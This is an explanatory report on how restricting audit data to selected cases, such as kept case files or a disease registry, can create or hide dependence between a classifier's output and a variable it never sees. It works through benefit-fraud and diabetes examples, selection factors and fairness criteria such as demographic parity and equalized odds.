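# How selecting cases can make a classifier's output depend on a variable it never sees

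## Background: selection, conditional independence and fairness measures

A classifier is a rule that uses the facts of a case to guess something uncertain, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Banks, employers and public agencies use classifiers to make decisions about people. Auditors check those decisions for discrimination, often by comparing how frequently the rule gives each output in different groups. They usually work from records that rarely cover everyone the rule judged. Selection bias arises when an association among the recorded cases differs from the association among all the cases. In one form, a classifier's output is unrelated to a person's group in the whole population but clearly related to it in the records, even though the classifier never had access to the group.

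### A fraud classifier and its case files

Suppose an agency pays housing benefit and runs a classifier over every claim to detect fraud. The classifier's inputs, X, are the claim form and the payment history. Its output, D, is 1 if it flags the claim and 0 if it does not. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the claim is fraudulent and 0 if it is not. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, uses the same example of fraud to point out that the outcome of a classification problem does not have to lie in the future. The fraud has either happened or not, and the agency is unsure which.

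The letter A stands for a variable that is not one of the classifier's inputs. In most work on fairness, A is a protected characteristic such as race, so A = 1 might mean that the claimant belongs to a particular ethnic minority. A could also be hidden information, such as whether a caseworker received a tip about the claimant and never entered it into the system. The same probability theory applies in both cases, but they raise different moral questions.

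A year later an auditor asks for the case files. The agency does not keep a file on every claim. A flag usually opens one, and caseworkers open others on their own initiative, perhaps more readily when they have had a tip or when the claimant belongs to the minority. The selection indicator S is 1 for claims with a file and 0 for the rest. The auditor sees only claims with S = 1, so every percentage in the audit is a percentage of those claims, which means the audit conditions on S = 1. Restricting the sample is a form of conditioning, according to the glossary in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, although people tend to think of conditioning as something an analyst does deliberately, by adjusting for a variable in a regression. The audit conditions on S = 1 whether or not the auditor chose the restriction or knows about it.

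The auditor's question probably concerns everyone whose claim the classifier screened. The target population is the set of people for whom a conclusion about fairness is supposed to be true.

### Independence and the odds ratio

Write P(D = 1 | A = 1) for the probability of a flag among cases with A = 1. The output D and the variable A are independent, written D ⊥ A, if

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 0).

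Knowing someone's A then gives no help in guessing whether the classifier flagged them. Conditional independence is the same requirement inside each level of some third variable W. D and A are independent given W, written D ⊥ A | W, if for every value w

P(D = 1 | A = 1, W = w) = P(D = 1 | A = 0, W = w).

Independence and conditional independence do not imply each other. If the classifier flags more claims from cities, and the minority lives mostly in cities, then flags and ethnicity are dependent overall but may still be independent among city claims and among rural claims. Two variables can also be independent overall but dependent within the levels of a third.

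To measure how strong a dependence is, it helps to use odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur. The odds ratio between D and A divides the odds of a flag when A = 1 by the odds of a flag when A = 0, which works out as

OR = [P(D = 1, A = 1) × P(D = 0, A = 0)] / [P(D = 1, A = 0) × P(D = 0, A = 1)].

If all four combinations of D and A occur, the odds ratio equals 1 exactly when D and A are independent. If a classifier flagged 10% of claims from the minority and 5% of all others, the odds would be 10/90 and 5/95, and the odds ratio would be about 2.11. Counting unflagged claims instead of flagged ones would change this to 1/2.11, so the strength of the association does not depend on which output the analyst labels as 1. Ratios of percentages lack this property. The odds ratio is also convenient because selection multiplies it by a single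 number, the selection factor, whatever the original flag rates were.

### Causal graphs and what conditioning does to them

Researchers draw causal graphs to work out which associations an auditor should expect, since probabilities alone are not enough to determine this. Each variable is a point, and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly. Many of the graph's assumptions are expressed by missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from A to D means assuming that changing A, with everything else held fixed, would not change D.

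Three patterns make up every path in such a graph. The first is the chain, as in X → D → S, where features of the claim (X) lead to a flag (D) and the flag leads to a file (S). The chain makes X and S associated, but conditioning on D removes the association if nothing else connects them. Among flagged claims, further details of the claim form then do not help predict which have files.

Two variables that share a cause are associated, and conditioning on that cause removes the association. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) uses the example of people who carry matches in their pockets. They get lung cancer more often because smoking leads to both the matches and the cancer. Among smokers alone, carrying matches does not predict lung cancer. Epidemiologists generally call this confounding, and the standard remedy is to adjust for the common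 cause.

By contrast, conditioning on a common effect can create an association between its causes. Suppose a genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease and have no other connection, so they are independent in the population. If a study includes only people with heart disease, a patient who lacks the variant must have become ill for some other reason, possibly smoking. Smokers are therefore more common among patients without the variant than among those with it. If the variant and smoking were the only two causes, every patient without one would have the other. A variable where two arrows meet, like heart disease here, is called a collider. The path through it carries no association unless we condition on it.

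Conditioning on a consequence of the collider has the same kind of effect. In the heart disease example, this would happen in a study of people who take a diuretic for their condition. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* describes a less obvious case, in which researchers accept a diagnosis of gout only if a joint aspiration (a sample of fluid from the joint) confirmed it. Rheumatologists perform that procedure more often than family doctors do, so the requirement fills the sample with rheumatology patients. Most of them came to the clinic with some rheumatic complaint, which makes gout appear to protect against rheumatoid arthritis. An auditor who receives only the benefit files that went to court is in a similar position, since a court case is a consequence of having a file.

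A general rule called d-separation combines the three patterns. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and choose a set of variables to condition on. The set blocks the path in either of two situations:

- the path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle variable is in the set;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants (its direct and indirect effects) is in the set.

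If a conditioning set blocks every path between two variables in a graph, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, they are generally dependent, although particular parameter values can cancel exactly and leave them independent. The graph does not show the sign or size of any dependence.

In the benefit agency the graph, leaving Y aside, is X → D → S ← A. The only path between D and A runs through S, which is a collider. Among all claims this path is closed and flags are independent of A, but restricting the data to claims with files (S = 1) opens it. The same can happen without an arrow from D to S. If caseworkers never see the flags but react to the same odd-looking claims as the classifier, the path is D ← X → S ← A, and restricting the data to S = 1 opens that one as well. Hernán and colleagues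 state the general condition that the variable governing selection is a common effect of two others, one of which is the exposure or a cause of it, and the other the outcome or a cause of it. In an audit, A is the exposure and D is the outcome. They also distinguish these structural associations from chance ones, which shrink as the sample grows. Structural associations do not, so an auditor with ten times as many files would get a more precise estimate of the same misleading number.

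### Berkson's hospital patients

The oldest well-known version of the problem comes from medicine. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, Berkson (1946) examined the two-by-two tables of counts that medical statisticians used to look for links between diseases. He observed that a laboratory scientist divides animals into groups before applying a treatment, while a statistician using hospital records groups patients after the events under study have happened. The resulting tables look the same but may need different interpretations.

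Berkson's example was gallbladder disease and diabetes. Suppose that the two are unrelated in the general population and that either can put a person in hospital. An inpatient without diabetes is there for some other reason, which may well be gallbladder disease, so gallbladder disease is more common among inpatients without diabetes than among people without diabetes in general. A table of inpatients then shows a link between the diseases that does not exist in the general population. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* describes Berkson's bias as the special case in which the whole sample comes from one level of the collider. A researcher who has data only on inpatients cannot detect the discrepancy by comparing them with people outside the hospital.

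The false association is negative in the simplest version but can also be positive, although textbooks often present it as necessarily negative. Peijnenburg (2025), in *Beyond Berkson*, shows that adding a third disease can flip the correlation between the first two from negative to positive. This flip is impossible if the third disease is independent of the first, of the second, and of having at least one of them, but two of these conditions are not enough to rule it out. Real hospital data can also show a positive association. In an illustration of Berkson's bias from Catalog of Bias, an online reference work on research errors, respiratory disease and disease of the locomotor system had relative odds of 4.06 among hospitalised people.

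Berkson had no causal graphs, and Hernán and colleagues credit Judea Pearl, and separately Peter Spirtes and co-authors, with first using them to describe the structure. Hernán and colleagues argued that many biases with separate names, including volunteer bias, nonresponse bias and the bias from patients dropping out of a trial, came from this one structure. They proposed reserving the term "selection bias" for associations that come from conditioning on a common effect.

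### Fairness measures

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, which *Classification* reduces to three basic kinds. All of them are properties of the joint distribution of A, Y and the classifier's output. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the same book, holds that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness.

Demographic parity is plain independence, D ⊥ A. The rule must give positive outputs at the same rate in each group:

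P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 0).

The rate ratio, P(D = 1 | A = 1) / P(D = 1 | A = 0), equals 1 under demographic parity. American employment audits use a version of it called the four-fifths rule. Under guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), regulators compare the selection rates of race, sex and ethnic groups, where a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the employer hires or promotes. ("Selection" here refers to the decision D, not to S.) They generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

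The rule's legal future is doubtful, though the ratio is still commonly used. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requested the opinion, has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but the commission had not issued one when National Law Review described the plan.

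The four-fifths rule needs some care when a positive output is bad for the person classified. The rule compares rates of favourable decisions, and for a benefit claimant the favourable decision is not to be flagged. If a classifier flags 10% of the minority and 5% of the majority, the ratio of unflagged rates is 90/95, or about 0.95, which is well above four-fifths even though the classifier flags the minority twice as often.

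Equalized odds, which *Classification* calls separation, requires D ⊥ A | Y. For a yes-or-no output this amounts to two equations:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0)

The first equalizes the true positive rate, the share of fraudulent claims that the classifier flags. The second equalizes the false positive rate, the share of honest claims that it flags. Supporters of the criterion care about who is harmed by the mistakes, and here much of that harm falls on honest claimants who are investigated.

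Sufficiency swaps the roles of output and outcome and requires Y ⊥ A | D. For each output d,

P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = 0).

Flagged claims should then be equally likely to be fraudulent in both groups. If 30% of flagged claims from one group are fraudulent, for example, 30% of those from the other should be too.

By definition, equalized odds conditions on Y and sufficiency conditions on D, while demographic parity and the rate ratio condition on neither. This difference matters even when the data cover everybody, because Y may be a common effect of X and A. A rule that ignores A can then satisfy demographic parity and still have different error rates in the two groups.

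Some analysts also condition on a variable W, such as education, and ask for equal rates among people with the same value of W. *Classification* warns that the choice of W can decide whether the test detects discrimination. An employer who wants to exclude a group might demand more schooling than the job needs, and a comparison among equally educated applicants would then miss the discrimination.

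An audit of case files conditions on selection (S = 1) without anyone having decided that it should. An auditor who sets out to check demographic parity actually compares P(D = 1 | A = 1, S = 1) with P(D = 1 | A = 0, S = 1). The error rates and the meaning of a flag are also conditional on S = 1.

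## How selection on an output and a hidden variable makes them dependent

### Four hundred claims

Suppose the benefit agency has 400 claims, and A = 1 means that a caseworker has received a private tip about the claimant. There is a tip for 200 of the claims. The classifier has no access to the tips, and it flags half of the claims with a tip and half of those without one, so there are 100 claims in each combination of D and A. The agency keeps a claim's file if the classifier flagged the claim or a tip exists.

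| | Tip (A = 1) | No tip (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (D = 1) | 100 claims, 100 files | 100 claims, 100 files |
| Not flagged (D = 0) | 100 claims, 100 files | 100 claims, no files |

An auditor who asks for the files receives 300 of them. In these files, the classifier flagged 100 of the 200 claims with a tip, or 50%, and all 100 of the claims without one. Among all 400 claims, the flag rate is 50% with or without a tip. Anyone who mistook the files for the whole caseload might think that the classifier had access to the tips and flagged claims with a tip less often because of them.

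The error is entirely in one column of the table. The agency kept every claim with a tip, so the 50% is correct. It kept nothing on the 100 unflagged claims without a tip, which would have brought the other rate down to 50%. As with Berkson's inpatients, a file without a tip must exist for some other reason, which here can only be a flag. AI researchers call this kind of inference "explaining away" (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013, *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*).

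The effect weakens when some claims get a file for no particular reason. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, work through a similar case with 100 guests at a party. Half of them ate tainted sandwiches and, independently, a tenth had flu. If either cause always brings on a fever and nothing else does, 10% of the feverish guests who ate the sandwiches have flu, compared with 100% of those who did not. If a fifth of the guests with neither cause also run a fever, the 100% falls to about 36%, which is still far above 10%.

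### The selection factor

Write p(d,a) for the retention probability, the chance that the agency has a file on a claim with output d and tip status a:

p(d,a) = P(S = 1 | D = d, A = a).

In the example p(0,0) is 0 and the other three are 1. By Bayes' rule, the share of the files that have a given combination of D and A is

P(D = d, A = a | S = 1) = p(d,a) × P(D = d, A = a) / P(S = 1).

To get the odds ratio among the files, multiply the shares for (1,1) and (0,0), then divide by the shares for (1,0) and (0,1). P(S = 1) appears twice above the line and twice below it, so it cancels. This leaves

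OR among selected cases = OR in the population × [p(1,1) × p(0,0)] / [p(1,0) × p(0,1)].

The last fraction is the selection factor. For the 400 claims, the population odds ratio is 1 and the selection factor is 0, so the odds ratio among the files is 0.

Epidemiologists have known this formula for decades. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give a short proof along the same lines and describe the factor as an interaction on the risk ratio scale. The phrase makes more sense after a rearrangement:

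selection factor = [p(1,1) / p(0,1)] / [p(1,0) / p(0,0)].

The top ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the chance of a file when there is a tip, and the bottom ratio is the corresponding factor when there is no tip. Selection does not change the odds ratio if the two ratios are equal.

The formula holds whether or not D and A are independent in the population. The factor multiplies the population's odds ratio, so a factor of 0.5 would make a real odds ratio of 2 look like 1. The formula also holds if the agency doesn't react to D or A directly, because each p(d,a) is an average over everything else that affects whether a claim gets a file, including the inputs X and perhaps the outcome Y. The classifier can follow a fixed rule or flag some claims at random.

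The factor depends only on the ratios between the retention probabilities. If a flood destroyed nine files in ten, regardless of their contents, every p(d,a) would fall to a tenth and the factor would stay the same. A small archive can therefore be sound for this purpose, even though one that covers 75% of all claims, as in the example, can be badly misleading.

### From odds ratios to gaps in flag rates

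Most people find a difference between two percentages easier to read than an odds ratio. For two binary variables that are independent in the population, Nguyen and colleagues proved exact formulas for the difference and for the covariance. Both contain the quantity

g = p(1,1) × p(0,0) − p(1,0) × p(0,1),

which is positive when the selection factor is above 1 and negative when it is below 1. In this report's notation, the gap in flag rates among the selected cases is

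P(D = 1 | A = 1, S = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0, S = 1) = g × P(D = 1) × P(D = 0) / [P(S = 1 | A = 1) × P(S = 1 | A = 0)].

The two probabilities in the denominator are the share of claims with a tip that have a file and the share of claims without a tip that have a file. For the 400 claims, these are 1 and 0.5, and g is −1, so the gap is −0.25/0.5 = −0.5. This matches the 50-point difference between 50% and 100%.

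The covariance of two variables coded 0 and 1 is the probability that both equal 1, minus the probability that independence would imply. Among selected cases it is

cov(D, A | S = 1) = g × P(D = 1) × P(D = 0) × P(A = 1) × P(A = 0) / P(S = 1)².

In the example, this comes to −1/9. Counting the files directly gives the same value. A third of them have both a flag and a tip, two-thirds have a flag, and two-thirds have a tip, and 1/3 − (2/3 × 2/3) = −1/9.

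Everything in these formulas except g is positive, so the sign of g determines the direction of the dependence on every scale. If D and A are already dependent in the population, only the odds ratio has such a simple relationship to selection.

### When selection leaves D and A independent

Suppose again that D and A are independent in the population. They remain independent among the selected cases exactly when g = 0, and this happens exactly when the retention probability is a product,

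p(d,a) = f(d) × h(a),

where f depends only on the output and h only on the hidden variable. One direction is immediate: putting the product into the selection factor gives f(1)h(1)f(0)h(0) above the line and the same four terms below it. For the other direction, assume that all four retention probabilities are positive and that the factor is 1. Let f(d) = p(d,0) and h(a) = p(0,a)/p(0,0). Multiplying these gives the correct value for (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) straight away. For (1,1) it gives p(1,0) × p(0,1)/p(0,0), which equals p(1,1) because the factor is 1.

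Suppose p(1,1) = 0.72, p(1,0) = 0.40, p(0,1) = 0.36 and p(0,0) = 0.20. A flag then doubles the chance that the agency keeps a file, with or without a tip, and a tip multiplies that chance by 1.8, with or without a flag. With 100 claims in each combination, the agency keeps 72, 40, 36 and 20 files. The flag rate is two-thirds both among files with a tip (72/108) and among files without one (40/60). This is higher than the true rate of 50%, but it is the same with or without a tip, as it is among all claims.

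The discarded claims differ in that the classifier flagged 30% of those with a tip and 43% of those without. The probabilities of being left out are 0.28, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.80, which give a factor of (0.28 × 0.80)/(0.60 × 0.64), or about 0.58.

The probability of keeping a claim is a product when the claim has to pass two separate filters. For example, one office might forward claims with a probability that depends on the flag, and a second might file what it receives with a probability that depends on the tip. At the benefit agency, there are instead two routes to a file, and either is enough. Suppose a flag leads to a file half the time, while caseworkers independently open files on 60% of claims with a tip and 20% of claims without one. The probability of having *no* file is then a product. The retention probabilities are 0.8 with both a flag and a tip, 0.6 with only one of them and 0.2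 with neither, which gives a factor of 0.44 among the kept claims and 1 among the discarded ones. Druzdzel and Henrion study this arrangement, known in AI as the noisy-OR gate, and show that the two causes are negatively dependent when the effect is present and independent when it is absent.

Could D and A be independent among both the kept and the discarded claims? This is possible only if selection ignores one of them. Independence among the kept claims requires

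p(1,1) × p(0,0) = p(1,0) × p(0,1),

and independence among the discarded claims requires

[1 − p(1,1)] × [1 − p(0,0)] = [1 − p(1,0)] × [1 − p(0,1)].

Multiplying out the second equation and using the first to cancel the products gives p(1,1) + p(0,0) = p(1,0) + p(0,1). The pair p(1,1) and p(0,0) therefore has the same sum and product as the pair p(1,0) and p(0,1). A sum and a product determine two numbers up to order, so the two pairs contain the same numbers. Either p(1,1) = p(1,0) and p(0,0) = p(0,1), in which case tips have no effect on retention, or p(1,1) = p(0,1) and p(0,0) = p(1,0), in which case flags have no effect.

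Shahar and Shahar (2017), in *A Theorem at the Core of Colliding Bias*, proved a version of this for variables with any number of values, and they also found that the result fails when the collider has three values instead of two. Their counterexample fits an agency that sends every claim to one of three archives. With 90 claims in each combination of D and A, the counts could be as follows:

| | D = 1, A = 1 | D = 1, A = 0 | D = 0, A = 1 | D = 0, A = 0 |
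|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive 1 | 36 | 20 | 27 | 15 |
| Archive 2 | 18 | 30 | 9 | 15 |
| Archive 3 | 36 | 40 | 54 | 60 |

Both variables affect which archive a claim goes to, yet the odds ratio is exactly 1 in every archive, so an auditor could study any one archive and correctly find no dependence. Merging archives 1 and 2 would create a dependence, because the combined counts of 54, 50, 36 and 30 have an odds ratio of 0.9.

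### How special is the product condition?

Exact products must be rare, because nothing forces four retention probabilities to satisfy an equation. An online note called *collider independence* simulates police stops in which race and a hidden factor are independent in the population and each multiplies the chance of a stop. The correlation between them is about zero among people the police stopped and −0.46 among people they did not. The note calls the exact-product condition a "knife edge", but under a stop rule that breaks it, with a selection factor of 0.75, the correlation among the people stopped is still only about −0.04.

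So a rule that is roughly a product may do little harm. There is some evidence that real selection can be like this, from Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*. They write the retention probability as

log p(d,a) = δ0 + δ1a + δ2d + δ3da,

which makes the selection factor equal to exp(δ3), and makes the product condition the same as δ3 = 0. They then looked at a British study that had recruited pregnant women in the early 1990s and followed the families for decades. A child's sex is a matter of chance, so a mother's education should not predict it, and among all the families it did not. By the time of a questionnaire at age 20, however, only 22% of the sons and 36% of the daughters were taking part, and participation was also more common when the mother had more education.

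Among the participants, a mother's education did predict her child's sex. The logistic regression coefficient, which is the change in the log odds of having a son for each step up in education, rose from −0.018 in the full sample to 0.116 among the participants, a shift of 0.134. The estimate of δ3 was 0.133. For the mother's smoking, the shift was −0.203 and the estimate was −0.238.

Gkatzionis and colleagues examined six maternal traits. All six were related to taking part in the questionnaire, but the study found clear evidence of an interaction only for education and smoking. Someone who checked only whether each trait affected participation would have expected distortion from all six. Some of the null results are weak. For depression, the standard error was 0.116, so there could be an interaction as large as the one for education. Still, it seems wrong to infer a large distortion just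 because selection depends heavily on both variables.

### Which way the dependence runs

In the 400 claims, flags and tips each make a file more likely, and among the files they are negatively dependent. The usual intuition is that a claim with a tip does not need a flag to get a file. This is right whenever a flag multiplies the chance of a file by less for claims with a tip than for claims without one.

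An agency could easily do the opposite. Suppose caseworkers rarely open a file for a single warning sign but nearly always open one when there are two, so that the retention probabilities are 0.9 for claims with both a flag and a tip, 0.2 for claims with only one of them, and 0.1 for claims with neither. Flags and tips still both make a file more likely. The factor is now 0.09/0.04 = 2.25, and with 100 claims in each combination, the flag rate is 82% among files with a tip and 67% among files without one, so the classifier appears to use the tips.

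Nguyen and colleagues reanalyse a case of this kind from Berkson's hospital tables. Diabetes and gallbladder disease are independent among 10 million people. The chance of being in the hospital sample is 0.41% for people with neither disease, 0.56% with diabetes alone, 0.45% with gallbladder disease alone and 0.93% with both. Having both diseases multiplies the chance by about 2.3, while the product of the separate multipliers is only about 1.5. The odds ratio between the two diseases among the patients is therefore about 1.5, even though no third disease is involved.

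An auditor who knows only roughly how an agency chooses its files can use Jiang and Ding's conditions, which don't require exact probabilities. The selection factor is at most 1 if D and A each raise the chance of selection and together raise it by no more percentage points than the sum of their separate increases. It is also at most 1 if each lowers the chance and together they lower it by at least the sum of their separate decreases. If one raises the chance and the other lowers it, the auditor can swap the labels of one variable's values so that both change the chance in the same direction. If the relabelled variables then meet the matching condition, the original selection factor is at least 1.

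These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In an example from Jiang and Ding, D and A each make selection less likely. The chance of selection is 0.8 for cases with neither, 0.6 or 0.4 for cases with only one, and 0.1 for cases with both. The combined reduction of 0.7 exceeds the sum of the separate reductions, 0.2 and 0.4, so the condition holds, and the factor is 1/3. If the chance for cases with both were 0.25 instead, the combined reduction would be only 0.55 and the condition would fail, but the factor would still be below 1, at 5/6.

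Nguyen and colleagues also consider the discarded cases. Suppose D and A each affect the chance of selection in a direction that doesn't depend on the other's value. If both raise it or both lower it, the dependence between D and A must be negative among the kept cases, the discarded cases or both. If one raises it and the other lowers it, the dependence must be positive in at least one of the two groups. A flag might instead raise the chance of a file for claims with a tip and lower it for claims without one, perhaps because a different office handles each kind. The dependence is then positive among the kept claims and negative among the discarded ones.

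It is risky to work out the sign from the rules of a single office. Druzdzel and Henrion constructed an example in which a third, unobserved cause reverses it. Their numbers would describe an agency that assigns claims at random to two offices:

| Chance of a file | Flag and tip | Flag only | Tip only | Neither | Selection factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
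| Office 2 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both offices together | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.19 |

Each office's files show a negative dependence, but the combined files show a positive one. The factor for the whole agency is computed from the average retention probabilities, and averaging does not preserve the product condition or the direction in which a rule departs from it. Noisy-OR rules are an exception. Druzdzel and Henrion showed that they always make the dependence among the kept cases negative, regardless of the unobserved cause.

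### How large it gets

Selection can make the output and the hidden variable only slightly dependent even when both have large effects on it. Suppose the agency keeps a file with probability 0.6 if a claim has both a flag and a tip, 0.5 if it has only a flag, 0.4 if it has only a tip and 0.3 if it has neither. A flag then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a file and a tip adds 10, and the selection factor is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. With 100 claims in each combination, the agency keeps 60, 50, 40 and 30 files. The flag rate among them is 60/100 = 60% with a tip and 50/80 = 62.5% without one, a gap most auditors would ignore.

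The size of the gap also depends on how common flags are, although the factor does not. If the classifier flags only 5% of claims, the same retention probabilities produce flag rates of 7.3% and 8.1%, a gap of less than one point. Rarer flags can also widen the gap. Under the earlier rule that keeps every claim with a flag or a tip, if the classifier flags 5% of claims, the flag rate among the files is 5% with a tip and 100% without one. The gap grows from 50 points to 95 because the archive now lacks nearly all of the claims without a tip.

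In these examples, selection depends on the flag itself. It may instead depend on a feature of the claim that the classifier also uses, as in the background example where caseworkers never see the flags. Let X = 1 mean that the payment history looks odd, and suppose that the agency keeps every claim with an odd history or a tip. With X in place of D, the 400-claim example shows that half of the files with a tip have an odd history, compared with all of the files without one. If the classifier flags 70% of claims with an odd history and 30% of the others, and flagging has no other link to selection, it flags 50% of the files with a tip and 70% of those without one. The 50-point gap in X thus produces a 20-point gap in D. A general result from Nguyen and colleagues gives the same answer by multiplying the gap in X by the effect of X on the flag rate, which here is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

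This structure also limits how far selection can move the rate ratio. The limit depends on two risk ratios in each group, one for the effect of the shared cause on the outcome and one for its effect on selection. Each group has a factor equal to the product of its two risk ratios divided by their sum minus one, and the limit is the product of the two groups' factors. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) calculates it for a range of values. If all four risk ratios are 4, selection can change the rate ratio by a factor of at most 5.2. If all four are 2, the same formula gives a limit of about 1.8. The actual distortion may be far smaller.

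Collider bias is even weaker when D and A don't affect selection but each shares one cause with it. Banack and colleagues summarise work showing that the bias is then typically below 5%, but can reach 10% to 25% when there are interactions or the variables are very common. They conclude that collider bias is small in many settings but can reverse the apparent direction of an effect.

Some classifiers output a score instead of a yes or no. For scores that follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, Gkatzionis and colleagues found that selection shifts the gap in average scores by δ3 times the variance, where δ3 is now the interaction between the score and A. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10, and each extra point makes a file about 3% more likely for claims without a tip but only 1% more likely for claims with one. Then δ3 is about −0.02 and the variance is 100,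 so selection lowers the average score of claims with a tip by about two points relative to the others. If each extra point had the same proportional effect in both groups, the files would contain unusually high scores, but the gap between the groups would be accurate.

Gkatzionis and colleagues also ran simulations in which the bias grew as the share of selected cases shrank. Unlike the flood that destroyed nine files in ten, their simulated selection rules did not reduce all the retention probabilities by the same proportion. As the share fell, the estimated interaction on the log scale grew, and the relationship between that interaction and the bias stayed the same.

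### Selection on the output alone

In many archives, whether a case is kept depends only on the classifier's output. To save space, a lender might keep every application that its classifier approves and a random third of those it rejects. The probability of keeping a case is then f(d), which is the product f(d)h(a) with h(a) = 1, so the selection factor is 1. If the classifier's approvals are independent of A among all applicants, they are also independent of A in the archive.

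Jiang and Ding point out that medical researchers rely on this fact in case-control studies, which recruit all or most of the people who have a disease and a small fraction of those who do not. As long as the researchers choose people without regard to exposure to the suspected cause, the odds ratio between exposure and disease is the same in the study as in the population.

When there is a real disparity, selecting on the output alone can change the ratio of approval rates, even though it leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Suppose the lender's classifier approves 150 of 300 applicants with A = 1, and 75 of 300 with A = 0. The approval rates are 50% and 25%, and the odds ratio is 3. The archive holds all the approved applications and a third of the rejected ones, which means 150 approvals and 50 rejections for A = 1, and 75 approvals and 75 rejections for A = 0. The odds of approval in the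 archive are 3 and 1, so the odds ratio is still 3, but the approval rates are now 75% and 50%. The four-fifths rule divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 0.67 in the archive and 0.50 for the full set of applicants.

Gkatzionis and colleagues derive the general formula for the rate ratio and confirm that the ratio can change even when δ3 is zero. It usually changes if the variables are dependent in the population and selection depends on the outcome variable, which is D in an audit. Selection on A alone changes neither measure, because it affects only how many people from each group are in the data, not the approval rate within each group.

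The rate ratio can shift enough to change the result of an audit. If the lender keeps only a tenth of the rejected applications, the approval rates in the archive are 91% and 77%, a ratio of 0.85. This passes the four-fifths rule, although the classifier approves one group half as often as the other.

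## Selection through the outcome, and comparisons of error rates

Some datasets include people based on an outcome, without regard to the classifier's output or the hidden variable. A disease registry lists people who fell ill, and a bank's file of bad debts lists borrowers who stopped paying. If the output and the hidden variable are both related to the outcome, selecting cases by outcome can make the two dependent, just as selecting by a flag or a tip can.

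### A diabetes registry

Suppose a health service uses a classifier to decide whom to invite for a diabetes test. The classifier has one input, X, which is 1 for people above a certain weight, and the service invites exactly those people, so D = X. A = 1 means a person belongs to an ethnic group in which diabetes is more common at any given weight. Weight has the same distribution among people with A = 1 and people with A = 0. Y = 1 means the person has diabetes, and everyone who has it eventually gets a diagnosis, whether or not they were invited.

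| | People | With diabetes (Y = 1) | Without (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, heavier (invited) | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| A = 1, lighter (not invited) | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A = 0, heavier (invited) | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A = 0, lighter (not invited) | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The service invites half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. The registry lists everyone with diabetes, which is 110 people in group 1 (A = 1) and 50 in group 0 (A = 0). Among them, the service invites 70 of the 110 in group 1 (64%) and 40 of the 50 in group 0 (80%). Among people outside the registry, it invites 30 of 90 in group 1 (33%) and 60 of 150 in group 0 (40%).

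Invitations and ethnicity become dependent in the registry even though its staff look at neither, because the graph is D ← X → Y ← A and selecting on the collider Y opens the path between D and A. Lighter people in group 0 rarely have diabetes, so most of that group's patients are heavy enough to have received an invitation, while group 1 has many lighter patients too. With the probability of diabetes in place of the retention probability, the selection factor is (0.7 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.4), or about 0.44, inside the registry and (0.3 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.75 outside it.

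Most datasets select on the outcome less sharply than this. Suppose researchers sample 80% of the people who have diabetes and 20% of those who do not. If a fraction π of some category of people has diabetes, the sample contains a fraction 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.6π of that category. The four retention probabilities are then 0.62, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.26, and the selection factor is (0.62 × 0.26)/(0.44 × 0.44), or about 0.83. In this sample the service invited 58% of group 1 and 63% of group 0, so the gap has shrunk from 16 points to about 4. The selection factor depends on the two sampling rates only through their ratio, which is 4 to 1 here. A ratio of 20 to 1 would give a factor of 0.56, and 100 to 1 would give 0.46.

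Case-control studies choose people this way. Their sampling preserves the odds ratio between a disease and a suspected cause, but not the odds ratio between two causes of the disease, here weight and ethnicity.

### Demographic parity without equalized odds

The percentages inside the registry are also the classifier's true positive rates, and the percentages outside it are the false positive rates. An auditor with complete data on all 400 people would get the same numbers, because a true positive rate includes only people with Y = 1. The classifier is a blind rule, meaning that its output does not change if A changes and X stays the same. It also satisfies demographic parity, but it fails equalized odds.

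If D and A are independent overall, they usually become dependent among people with the same outcome. The argument about kept and discarded claims applies again, with Y in the place of S. For a yes-or-no outcome, a blind rule with demographic parity can therefore satisfy equalized odds only if A makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same output, or the output does not help predict the outcome within either group.

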